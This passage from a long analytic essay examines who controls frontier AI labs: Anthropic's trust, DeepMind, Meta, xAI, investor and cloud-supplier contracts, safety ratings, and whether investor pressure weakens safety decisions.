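The best-known criticism is that the trust may have no real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the IPO, argued that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The argument was persuasive largely because the public didn't know what share of stockholders had to agree. The trust would be nearly worthless if 51% could dissolve it, but strong if that took 90%.

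Anthropic has mainly replied that the trust is an experiment and that the company needs some way to correct mistakes. A body that nobody can remove has its own dangers. Jesse Fried made this point to Fortune (2026) about the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who "could do whatever they wanted, no matter how much damage it would inflict" on the parent company. Trustees with no financial stake would likewise lose no money if they damaged Anthropic for a bad reason. Some override is therefore defensible, but that doesn't explain why the exact terms should be secret. Publishing the trust agreement would answer much of the criticism with little apparent downside.

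Founders and employees now hold the override, so investors seem unable to dissolve the trust by themselves. That answers part of the objection, but the trust exists partly to check the people who run Anthropic, and they now hold one of the two blocs of votes needed to overrule it. The check is strongest when the staff are divided or side with the trustees. If the staff are loyal to their leaders, the check may be no stronger than the OpenAI board's power was in 2023.

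Critics have also complained that the trust is slow to use its power. Two of the original five trustees left, Jason Matheny in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and the trust did not replace them quickly. Kreps joined the board only in 2024. By October 2026, both the trustees and the board again had vacancies.

Part of the delay is innocent, because the trust needs people who understand a fast-moving industry but have no financial interest in it, and those who understand it often do. A technology executive, for example, may end up running a competitor, supplier or large customer of Anthropic. The trust also became more active in 2026, when it put Narasimhan on the board and added Cuéllar, Bernanke and Stubbs as trustees. Still, an empty board seat directly reduces the trust's only formal power, and the months before an IPO that rewrote the company's voting rules were a poor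 time to have one.

The third complaint is about the trustees' expertise. Anthropic's prospectus describes trustees with experience in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four in office in October came from global health, defence policy, economics and physics, and none had made a career in AI safety. Of the original trustees, Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, had the strongest technical background in the subject. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

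In the trust's defence, its job is to pick directors, not to evaluate models. Bernanke led an independent institution through a financial crisis, and Stubbs has long advised officials on dangerous technologies. Such people may be better than a machine-learning researcher at judging character and resisting pressure from powerful executives. But the directors they chose, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, are not AI researchers either, though they have run large organisations, and two of them make up the safety and risk committee. If Dario Amodei tells them a model is safe enough to release, they need someone outside management who can tell them when he is wrong. The trust could address this by appointing an AI safety specialist to its vacant board seat.

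## Labs with no separate mission body: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no trust or nonprofit that chooses directors to serve a mission. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists Google DeepMind and Meta as for-profit companies, and xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024. If the unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic affect safety decisions, those two companies should behave differently from the other three in ways that other factors don't explain.

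### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind's founders sold their London company to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board, which the public learned about only through a leak. Three years later, according to the Oxford Martin School, DeepMind still refused to say who sat on the board, what it discussed or whether it had ever officially met.

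Google may have promised more than that in a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The news site 9to5Google, relaying a report in the magazine *1843*, attributes the description of the contract to one unnamed person familiar with the sale. The contract reportedly prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". On paper, that is more direct power over a model than Anthropic's trust has. But the board would have gained this power only once somebody decided that DeepMind had built such a system, and the public account doesn't specify who.

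DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more legal independence. They suggested, among other things, a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI this powerful. Google reportedly replied that this made little sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. In 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that the talks were over. Fudzilla, a technology news site, reports that he also said an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

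The details of the talks come from unnamed people, but Google clearly kept control. Two years later it merged DeepMind with another of its AI teams to form Google DeepMind. Google's refusal to give DeepMind a separate mission body is a rare reported case of an owner doing so, and timing may partly explain it. OpenAI's nonprofit existed before the company had any investors, and Anthropic created its trust while it was still raising money from investors who could decline to invest if they disliked the terms. DeepMind's founders had already sold their shares, so they had little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

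### Who can stop a Gemini release

In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's title and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

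Kavukcuoglu or Pichai can presumably hold back a release of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Alphabet's board could order them to do so, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have enough votes to replace the board. Google has no known body outside this chain of command that can block a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found it unclear who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. Its reviewers also criticized the lack of any internal or external audit of the lab's safety framework.

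Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro in the summer of 2026, missing its planned release dates. Engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritize coding ability, so the delay isn't evidence that anyone used a safety veto.

Brin's role also makes it harder to separate investors from management. One engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" with the company's AI work. One of Alphabet's two controlling stockholders is therefore helping the lab catch up with its competitors, and can influence it without going through the board.

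### What founder votes protect

Meta has two main classes of stock. Class A has one vote per share, and Class B, most of which belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, has ten. This structure can let a founder keep control after selling most of the company. For example, if a founder held 10 Class B shares and everyone else held 90 Class A shares, the founder would have 100 votes and the others would have 90.

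Investors can pressure a founder like Zuckerberg, but they can't force him to give in. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged Meta to cut jobs and limit its spending on virtual worlds to $5 billion a year. Meta's share price had fallen steeply, and within weeks the company laid off 11,000 people. But it kept spending on virtual worlds, and the division responsible lost more in 2023 than in 2022.

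Elon Musk has similar control over xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists it as "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". Investors who want a stake in xAI now have to buy shares in all of SpaceX, including its rocket and satellite businesses. Those who dislike how xAI tests its models have no separate xAI shares to sell and can't outvote Musk on SpaceX's board.

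These votes protect a founder from investors, but not necessarily a mission. Stockholders could not vote Zuckerberg out for delaying a dangerous model for a year, at a cost of billions, or for releasing it tomorrow against the advice of his whole safety team. He and Musk own a great deal of stock, so they gain personally when a profitable product raises the share price. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees at least have a written duty to a purpose. Anthropic's founders also have strong voting power, but they share control with the trust.

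At Meta and xAI, a cautious policy lasts only as long as the founder supports it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta's safety framework gives the board no stated power over releases. At xAI, they found no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and they considered the company's risk thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result.

Founder control at Meta helps test whether investors' power to replace a chief executive explains weaker safety policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, its stockholders could not have forced this by threatening to replace him. Competition, the share price or his own preferences are more plausible causes,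 and any of them could also contribute at companies where investors have more votes.

### The AI Now Institute's comparison

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, studied whether a company's structure affects what it does. The AI Now Institute, which researches AI in the public interest, published the study in November 2026. Lévesque compares the conduct of Google, a conventional corporation, with that of OpenAI and Anthropic. Because OpenAI has changed its legal form over time, it can also be compared with its earlier self.

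Lévesque finds that all three companies start from the belief that AI is too important to leave to corporate incentives. Yet they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market", putting financial interest first, largely because they have to keep raising funds. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an announcement of the study, says that structure alone doesn't make companies live up to their missions, and that structures meant to balance profit with wider responsibilities can't withstand financial pressure. Lévesque expects stock market listings to increase that pressure. But listings also give activists new tools, because outsiders can buy shares and securities law requires public companies to disclose more.

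The first part is easy to accept, because the law on public benefit corporations leaves directors wide discretion and OpenAI's nonprofit board could not keep Sam Altman out after dismissing him. The claim that all three companies always favour money goes much further, and it depends on which companies and decisions a study examines.

Every company in the comparison is a leading AI developer, and becoming one takes enormous sums. A lab that turned down investment to protect its mission would probably have fallen behind and been left out of the sample, so the finding that these companies all pursue money may partly reflect how they were selected. The sample of decisions may also be skewed, because funding rounds and restructurings are public, while a company that shelves a product for safety reasons may never tell anyone. The public learned that OpenAI's safety committee had formally asked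 for two delays only because its chair had to testify in court.

A good counterexample would be a decision that cost a company a lot of money, served its stated mission and had no convincing commercial explanation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon comes close. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products.

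It is more reasonable to treat Anthropic's refusal as a real but limited exception to the claim that companies always put money first. Anthropic may have gained something from it, such as loyal staff or customers who admired the stand, but if any sacrifice can count as marketing, no decision could disprove that claim. The exception is limited because Anthropic still did other military work, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized the company over a reported link to a strike on a school that killed many civilians.

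The same episode supports Lévesque's narrower point about structure. OpenAI, which also has a mission body, signed. Nolan's account does not connect Anthropic's refusal to its trust, so its managers' views may explain the decision just as well.

In 2018, after protests over an earlier defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. Because the pledge was a company policy and wasn't in the charter, Google didn't need the consent of a trust, a nonprofit or its stockholders. More than 580 employees later signed a letter against the Pentagon deal, and a group of DeepMind staff in London began a campaign for a union, but neither effort gave employees a vote on the contract.

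### Safety ratings and legal form

For the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0. Anthropic came first and OpenAI second.

| Company | Separate mission body | Overall grade and score | Governance grade | Approximate average of the other five areas |
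| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | C+ (2.66) | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | C (2.28) | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | None | C (2.01) | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | None | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | None | F (0.65) | F | 0.5 |

The overall scores can't show whether legal form improves safety, because legal form is part of what the experts graded. One governance indicator is whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic can therefore earn credit for its trust even if the trust has never changed a decision. The last column averages the published letter grades for the five areas other than governance, so it is only approximate.

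The order stays the same when governance is excluded from the ratings, but OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by only about 0.1 points. The gap between Google DeepMind and xAI is much larger, at about 1.5 points, although neither has a mission body.

The grades also partly measure openness. The experts relied mainly on public documents and a voluntary company survey, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A company with good internal safeguards that discloses little could therefore score worse than a more open company with weak ones. Five companies answered the survey. For the first time, xAI did not, which may have contributed to its fall from fourth place to seventh.

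Even perfectly accurate grades for these five companies would not isolate the effect of legal form, because only Anthropic has a trust and only OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit. The effect of anything else unusual about Anthropic, such as its founders' opinions or the kind of researchers it attracts, would look like an effect of the trust.

The founders' opinions make it especially hard to tell whether a lab's structure itself improves its safety grades. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the two leading labs that rejected the conventional corporate form did so largely because they were worried about AI safety. People with those worries would probably have tested their models more carefully in an ordinary corporation too, so their concern could explain both the unusual structure and the better grades.

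Regulation makes the comparison harder still, because it pushes companies with different structures towards similar behaviour. All five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Ratings can also change without a change in company structure. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, while Zuckerberg's control of the company stayed the same.

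## Cloud and chip companies as investors and suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI buy most of their compute from cloud companies, and several of those companies, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, also own stock in the labs they supply. Even without a vote, these investors may be able to slow chip deliveries, withhold money they promised conditionally, or use rights they negotiated in a contract.

### Money paid and money promised

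Headline figures for these deals often combine money already paid with money the investor will pay only if the lab meets certain conditions. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that only $10 billion of that was immediate and the other $30 billion depended on milestones. Amazon paid $5 billion the same month and promised up to $20 billion more.

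Accounts based on Anthropic's prospectus give different totals for the conditional money. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports up to $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the contracts filed with the prospectus, reports $30 billion from Google. Part of the difference may come from Google's option to buy stock alongside the IPO, which could reduce the later financing by up to $10 billion.

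| Investor | Paid to Anthropic before the IPO | Further money, on conditions | Anthropic's minimum spending with the investor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About $8 billion from 2023, then $5 billion in April 2026 | Up to $15 billion or $20 billion | $110.0 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google | At least $2.55 billion by January 2025, then $10 billion in 2026 | Up to $20 billion or $30 billion | $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |
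| Microsoft | Some or all of a $5 billion commitment | Not known | $44.9 billion, to June 2033 |
| Nvidia | Some or all of a $10 billion commitment | Not known | None directly; Anthropic rents Nvidia chips through cloud companies |

Microsoft and Nvidia made their commitments on 18 November 2025, when Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The two investors paid at least part of the money in a funding round in February 2026. The table leaves out the private stock sale in November 2026, in which Google, Microsoft and Nvidia took part.

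Contracts limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%. Google holds about 14%, according to court documents. Zinner notes that each investor can waive its own limit. The limits therefore probably protect the investors, perhaps from merger reviews or accounting rules, more than they protect Anthropic.

Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its 12% limit suggests, because much of it is in convertible notes. Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of interest-free notes that have not converted because conversion would put it over the limit. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that Amazon valued its whole position at $238.7 billion on 30 September. The share prices behind that valuation imply that Amazon would own roughly 17% to 19% of Anthropic if all the notes converted.

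Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to press reports cited in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. A year later Microsoft held about 27% of the company. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced investments from two other suppliers, $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon. Amazon would pay $15 billion first and the remaining $35 billion when OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

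Nvidia's investment was far smaller than one it had discussed earlier. In September 2025 it had announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres full of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 Nvidia's competitor AMD offered OpenAI stock instead of money, giving it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages if it bought enough AMD chips and met other targets.

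### How an investment returns as revenue

Suppose a cloud company, Hazel, pays $10 billion for 10% of an AI lab, Rowan, and Rowan agrees to spend $10 billion on Hazel's cloud over the next four years. Both companies are invented. Providing the computing costs Hazel $6 billion in chips, electricity and staff. Meanwhile, other investors buy Rowan's stock at a price that raises its value from $100 billion to $300 billion. Ignoring tax and dilution, the deal has these effects:

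| Event | Hazel's cash | Hazel's reported results | Rowan's cash | Rowan's reported results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazel buys the stock | Down $10 billion | No effect | Up $10 billion | No effect, because selling stock isn't revenue |
| Rowan buys computing | Up $4 billion after costs | $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of profit | Down $10 billion | $10 billion of expenses |
| Rowan's value triples | No effect | $20 billion gain | No effect | No effect |
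| Total | Down $6 billion | $24 billion of profit | No change | $10 billion of expenses |

Hazel has reported $24 billion of profit while its cash has fallen by $6 billion. Most of the profit is a gain on shares it hasn't sold. Rowan has spent all of Hazel's money, but it has trained its models.

Hazel's revenue is real because Rowan used the computers. But anyone looking at Hazel's sales could mistake them for independent demand when Hazel supplied the money. If Rowan never earns enough from its own customers to replace that money, the sales will stop and Hazel's shares in Rowan will lose value at the same time. Hazel would still own the data centres. One cloud company wrote in an internal document obtained by FTC staff that it could resell the capacity or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

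The FTC staff call this arrangement "circular spending". According to the public reports they collected, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, which had invested $8 billion, and at least $3 billion with Google, which had invested $2.55 billion. Internal documents suggested that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. But one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two.

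Anthropic's more recent contracts are much larger than the investments that came with them. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the company's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at $276.2 billion. Based on the figures above, the three had invested about $31 billion before the IPO, or roughly $1 for every $9 that Anthropic must now spend with them. Most of the rest will have to come from customers and other investors. These contracts are therefore less "circular" than those of 2024, but Anthropic now owes its suppliers far more.

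Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and by September the roughly $13 billion it was known to have paid had become a position worth $238.7 billion on paper. The notes are a debt for Anthropic, so it records a loss when their value rises. Cape Fear Advisors found a charge of $94.3 billion for this in the first nine months of 2026, though it involved no cash payment. Such charges help explain how Anthropic could have a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year and, by Mowshowitz's calculation, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

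Broadcom, a chip company, finances Anthropic without giving it cash. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reports that Anthropic is leasing $161.2 billion of equipment from Broadcom. Under a separate agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of this rent by issuing notes to Broadcom. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion in notes would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The rate on new notes rises to 13% during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

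### Contract terms that give suppliers influence

The FTC study is an unusually detailed account of these contracts, though the confidential evidence behind it ends in September 2024. The agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The published version often conceals which company a document came from. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and two commissioners partly dissented (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

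Exclusivity is a supplier's most obvious source of leverage over a lab. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies confirmed the arrangement in 2023, so for years OpenAI couldn't respond to a dispute by moving its work to another provider. A related contract term, parity, entitles the supplier to the same models at the same time as the lab's own customers. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.

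A parity clause may prevent a lab from limiting a risky model to its own service at first. A lab might want to do this for the first month so that it can watch how people use the model and withdraw it quickly. Under a strict parity clause, it would have to give the cloud partner's customers access at the start or make everyone wait. The clause doesn't let the supplier demand an earlier release, and it could delay a release if the supplier's cloud isn't ready.

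Revenue sharing gives a supplier a direct interest in an AI company's sales. Anthropic pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft a fee when it sells Claude through their clouds. Rijo reports that such fees apply to nearly half of Anthropic's sales. If Anthropic delays a model, these companies may lose fees, and their shares in Anthropic may fall in value. But they still collect minimum payments for computing, so they lose less from a delay than they would if Anthropic paid only for the computing it used.

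Some suppliers also have access to the models themselves. FTC staff found that more than one partnership gave the cloud company access to core technology, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Such rights weaken a lab's bargaining position because the supplier can manage without the lab. They also raise a safety question, because the public documents don't settle whether a lab that withholds a model from release can stop a licensed partner from using it.

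Other terms give the supplier information and a chance to comment. At least one agreement let a cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The FTC staff noted that companies had used these rights to varying degrees. A right to consultation doesn't let a supplier veto a decision, but it does let the supplier object to a planned delay before the public knows about it.

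Chips are scarce, so a supplier's decisions about who gets them matter too. The cloud companies gave their lab partners some discounts much larger than those they advertised, and Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. Losing such an arrangement would be expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Labs also help design their partners' chips and adapt their own software to those chips, which makes switching suppliers harder.

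Microsoft gave up some of its control when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under the terms the companies announced then, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts, but OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. Developers could buy access to the models only through Microsoft's cloud or from OpenAI, which ran its own service on that cloud. This exclusivity and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue were to last until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. Without the panel, OpenAI would have had a financial reason to claim too early that it had done so.

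### Milestones and termination

Google's conditional funding has the clearest connection to release decisions. According to Zinner, Anthropic can request it until December 2030, subject to conditions in certain compute contracts and to targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses a revenue target, Google can defer the money. A lab that held back its best model might miss such a target, and could then lose an investment as well as sales.

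The size of this threat is hard to judge because Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it filed. It says it has exceeded them so far, and at the end of June it had not drawn any of the money. Amazon's further funding becomes available in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, so it rewards expanding data centres rather than selling a particular model.

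Anthropic can't easily leave its largest contracts. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

The agreements with SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that includes xAI, are much looser. They provide up to $120.5 billion of capacity into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can then avoid years of payments if demand falls, but Elon Musk, who controls a competing lab, can also withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute on three months' notice. No other supplier is known to have such a simple way to hurt Anthropic. SpaceX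 has no known investment in Anthropic, so this power comes entirely from the supply contract.

### Non-voting stock and rival suppliers

Anthropic's strategic investors, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, hold non-voting stock, so they cannot use it to choose the company's directors. Under British merger law, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can still review a minority investment if it gives the investor "material influence" over the other company's policy. In assessing that influence, the CMA may consider commercial ties as well as votes.

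The CMA examined the same three partnerships as the FTC. In September 2024 it closed the Amazon case without deciding how much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's British business was too small for the merger rules to apply. That November it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, taking into account OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for compute. These findings concern commercial policy in general, not safety, and predate the much larger contracts of 2026.

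Both labs have since added suppliers. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as one pool. In a funding announcement, Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, but no company has exclusive control of its chip supply. If Amazon threatened to withhold chips over a delayed model, Google would have a good reason to offer more. FTC staff found that at least one cloud company valued its partnership partly because it kept a leading lab from training only on a competitor's chips.

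Some suppliers need Anthropic more than others do. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each contract with the supplier's total revenue:

| Supplier | Yearly value of Anthropic's commitment, as a share of the supplier's revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai, a cloud company | 39% |
| SpaceX | 63% |

The three large clouds could lose Anthropic's business without serious damage to their revenue, although Amazon would have a huge paper loss if Anthropic failed. Broadcom, Akamai and SpaceX would find Anthropic's business much harder to replace, which may discourage SpaceX from using its 90-day exit.

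Having several suppliers protects a lab against threats from any one of them, but less against preferences they all share. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all benefit when Anthropic grows, because they earn money from Claude's sales and hold Anthropic stock, even though each also offers competing models. The size of Anthropic's contracts already creates commercial pressure without any of them making threats.

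### Anthropic's commitments compared with its revenue

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026. By 10 November they had risen to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), and nearly all of that was for computing and the infrastructure behind it. The total is about 27 times Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, which was $33.2 billion. The payment schedule is more useful than that ratio, which is misleading because it compares bills that run until 2045 with nine months of sales.

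| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | About $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | About $30 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, the first year's payments would slightly exceed its revenue, and the largest annual payments come later. Compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of third-quarter revenue. To keep that proportion, Anthropic would need revenue averaging about $202 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, about three times the current rate.

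Tripling would be modest compared with Anthropic's recent growth, since its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. But the company expects its growth rate to decline, and its customers' spending commitments are far weaker than its own. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

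If the total includes the full value of the SpaceXAI agreements, an early exit from them could reduce it by tens of billions of dollars. But it excludes a further purchase of Google-designed chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. With that purchase, Anthropic's planned spending exceeds $1 trillion.

Anthropic can afford the near-term payments. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it raised roughly $117 billion more, before fees, by selling stock in November. The total, about $249 billion, could pay the first year's compute bill three times even if the company had no customers. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans its purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

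These reserves would also cover a costly safety delay. If Anthropic held back a model for six months and its quarterly revenue stayed at $17 billion instead of continuing to grow by 47% a quarter, it would give up about $27.5 billion in revenue, or 11% of the $249 billion. Its compute bill would not fall, and Google might defer some of its conditional funding, but Anthropic could still pay its suppliers. The reserves would protect it less in 2028, when it will probably have spent much of the money and its yearly compute bill will be well over $100 billion.

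Stockholders may react before the suppliers have any reason to worry. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion earlier in 2026, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated that they were assuming revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. The IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion. A delay that Anthropic could easily afford might still lower its share price if it made investors doubt that revenue would grow that much.

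## The argument that investors weaken safety, premise by premise

Critics who think investors make AI less safe usually point to the huge sums involved and skip the steps in between. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Frontier labs need outside capital.
2. Those who supply it want returns, which strict safety policies reduce or delay.
3. They have means to press the labs.
4. Some safety measures cost revenue or time.
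5. Managers give way.

The conclusion is that labs make weaker safety decisions than they otherwise would.

Investors weaken safety if a lab does less to ensure it than it would have done without them, even if its safety spending rises every year. A lab could abandon a safety commitment for reasons unrelated to its investors. The premises must also all be true of the same decision. Amazon's wish for more revenue from Claude doesn't explain a release if Amazon had no way to affect that release.

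### Labs need outside capital

At first glance, Anthropic seems to be a counterexample, because it has enough cash to risk annoying an investor. Mowshowitz calculates from its prospectus that it had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and the share sales of November 2026 added more than $100 billion.

But its compute commitments are far larger than its reserves, so the cash makes it independent only temporarily. If investors influence safety decisions, their influence should be weakest just after a large funding round and grow as the cash runs down.

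The premise is weaker for Google and Meta, which can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits. It fits OpenAI well, since OpenAI is preparing its own public offering.

### Investors want returns that strict policies reduce or delay

Safety can be a selling point. Banks and hospitals want a model that doesn't leak data or obey instructions hidden in an email, and they may pay more for one. An investor in a lab that sells to them therefore has a reason to want good safety work.

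This covers the risks that customers bear themselves. A bank gains little from safeguards that stop a stranger using the same model to design a pathogen, and may find them a nuisance if they block legitimate questions. Some safety positions can also lose customers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also told investors its stance on AI safety could bring "political backlash".

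Another objection is that an investor such as a pension fund holds shares in thousands of companies, all of which an AI catastrophe could damage. New York City's public pension funds, for example, held only about $7 million of Anthropic stock in October 2026, out of total assets of roughly $330 billion, according to 方 (2026), in *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險*.

If a safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the funds would lose $700,000. Suppose an AI disaster would reduce the value of everything else they own by 1%, or $3.3 billion. The delay would then be worth it to them if it lowered the chance of that disaster by about one in 4,700. The funds probably own Alphabet and Amazon shares too, so their total exposure to Anthropic is larger, but caution would still be worth it to them under a wide range of assumptions.

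The objection is weaker for investors with the most at stake in a lab. A venture fund with half its money in one company loses 5% of its value if that company's shares fall by 10%. Limited liability also caps the fund's losses from a disaster, because stockholders can lose their investment but don't have to pay the victims. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Other people would bear any harm beyond what the company and its insurers could pay, and an investor who thought only about returns would ignore that harm.

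Even diversified investors may do little about the risk. Any one fund that campaigned for a safer release policy would pay the full cost of the campaign but share the benefit with every other investor. Its managers may also be judged on how the fund's returns this year compare with those of other funds, and a catastrophe that hit every fund equally wouldn't hurt that comparison.

Investors don't seem to punish weak safety ratings much either. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's rating twice, in October 2024 and October 2025, while the company's valuation rose by more than $900 billion. Investors may have disagreed with the ratings or never looked at them.

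So the premise is plausible for venture funds and strategic investors, and doubtful for a pension fund that thinks carefully about its whole portfolio.

### Investors have means to press

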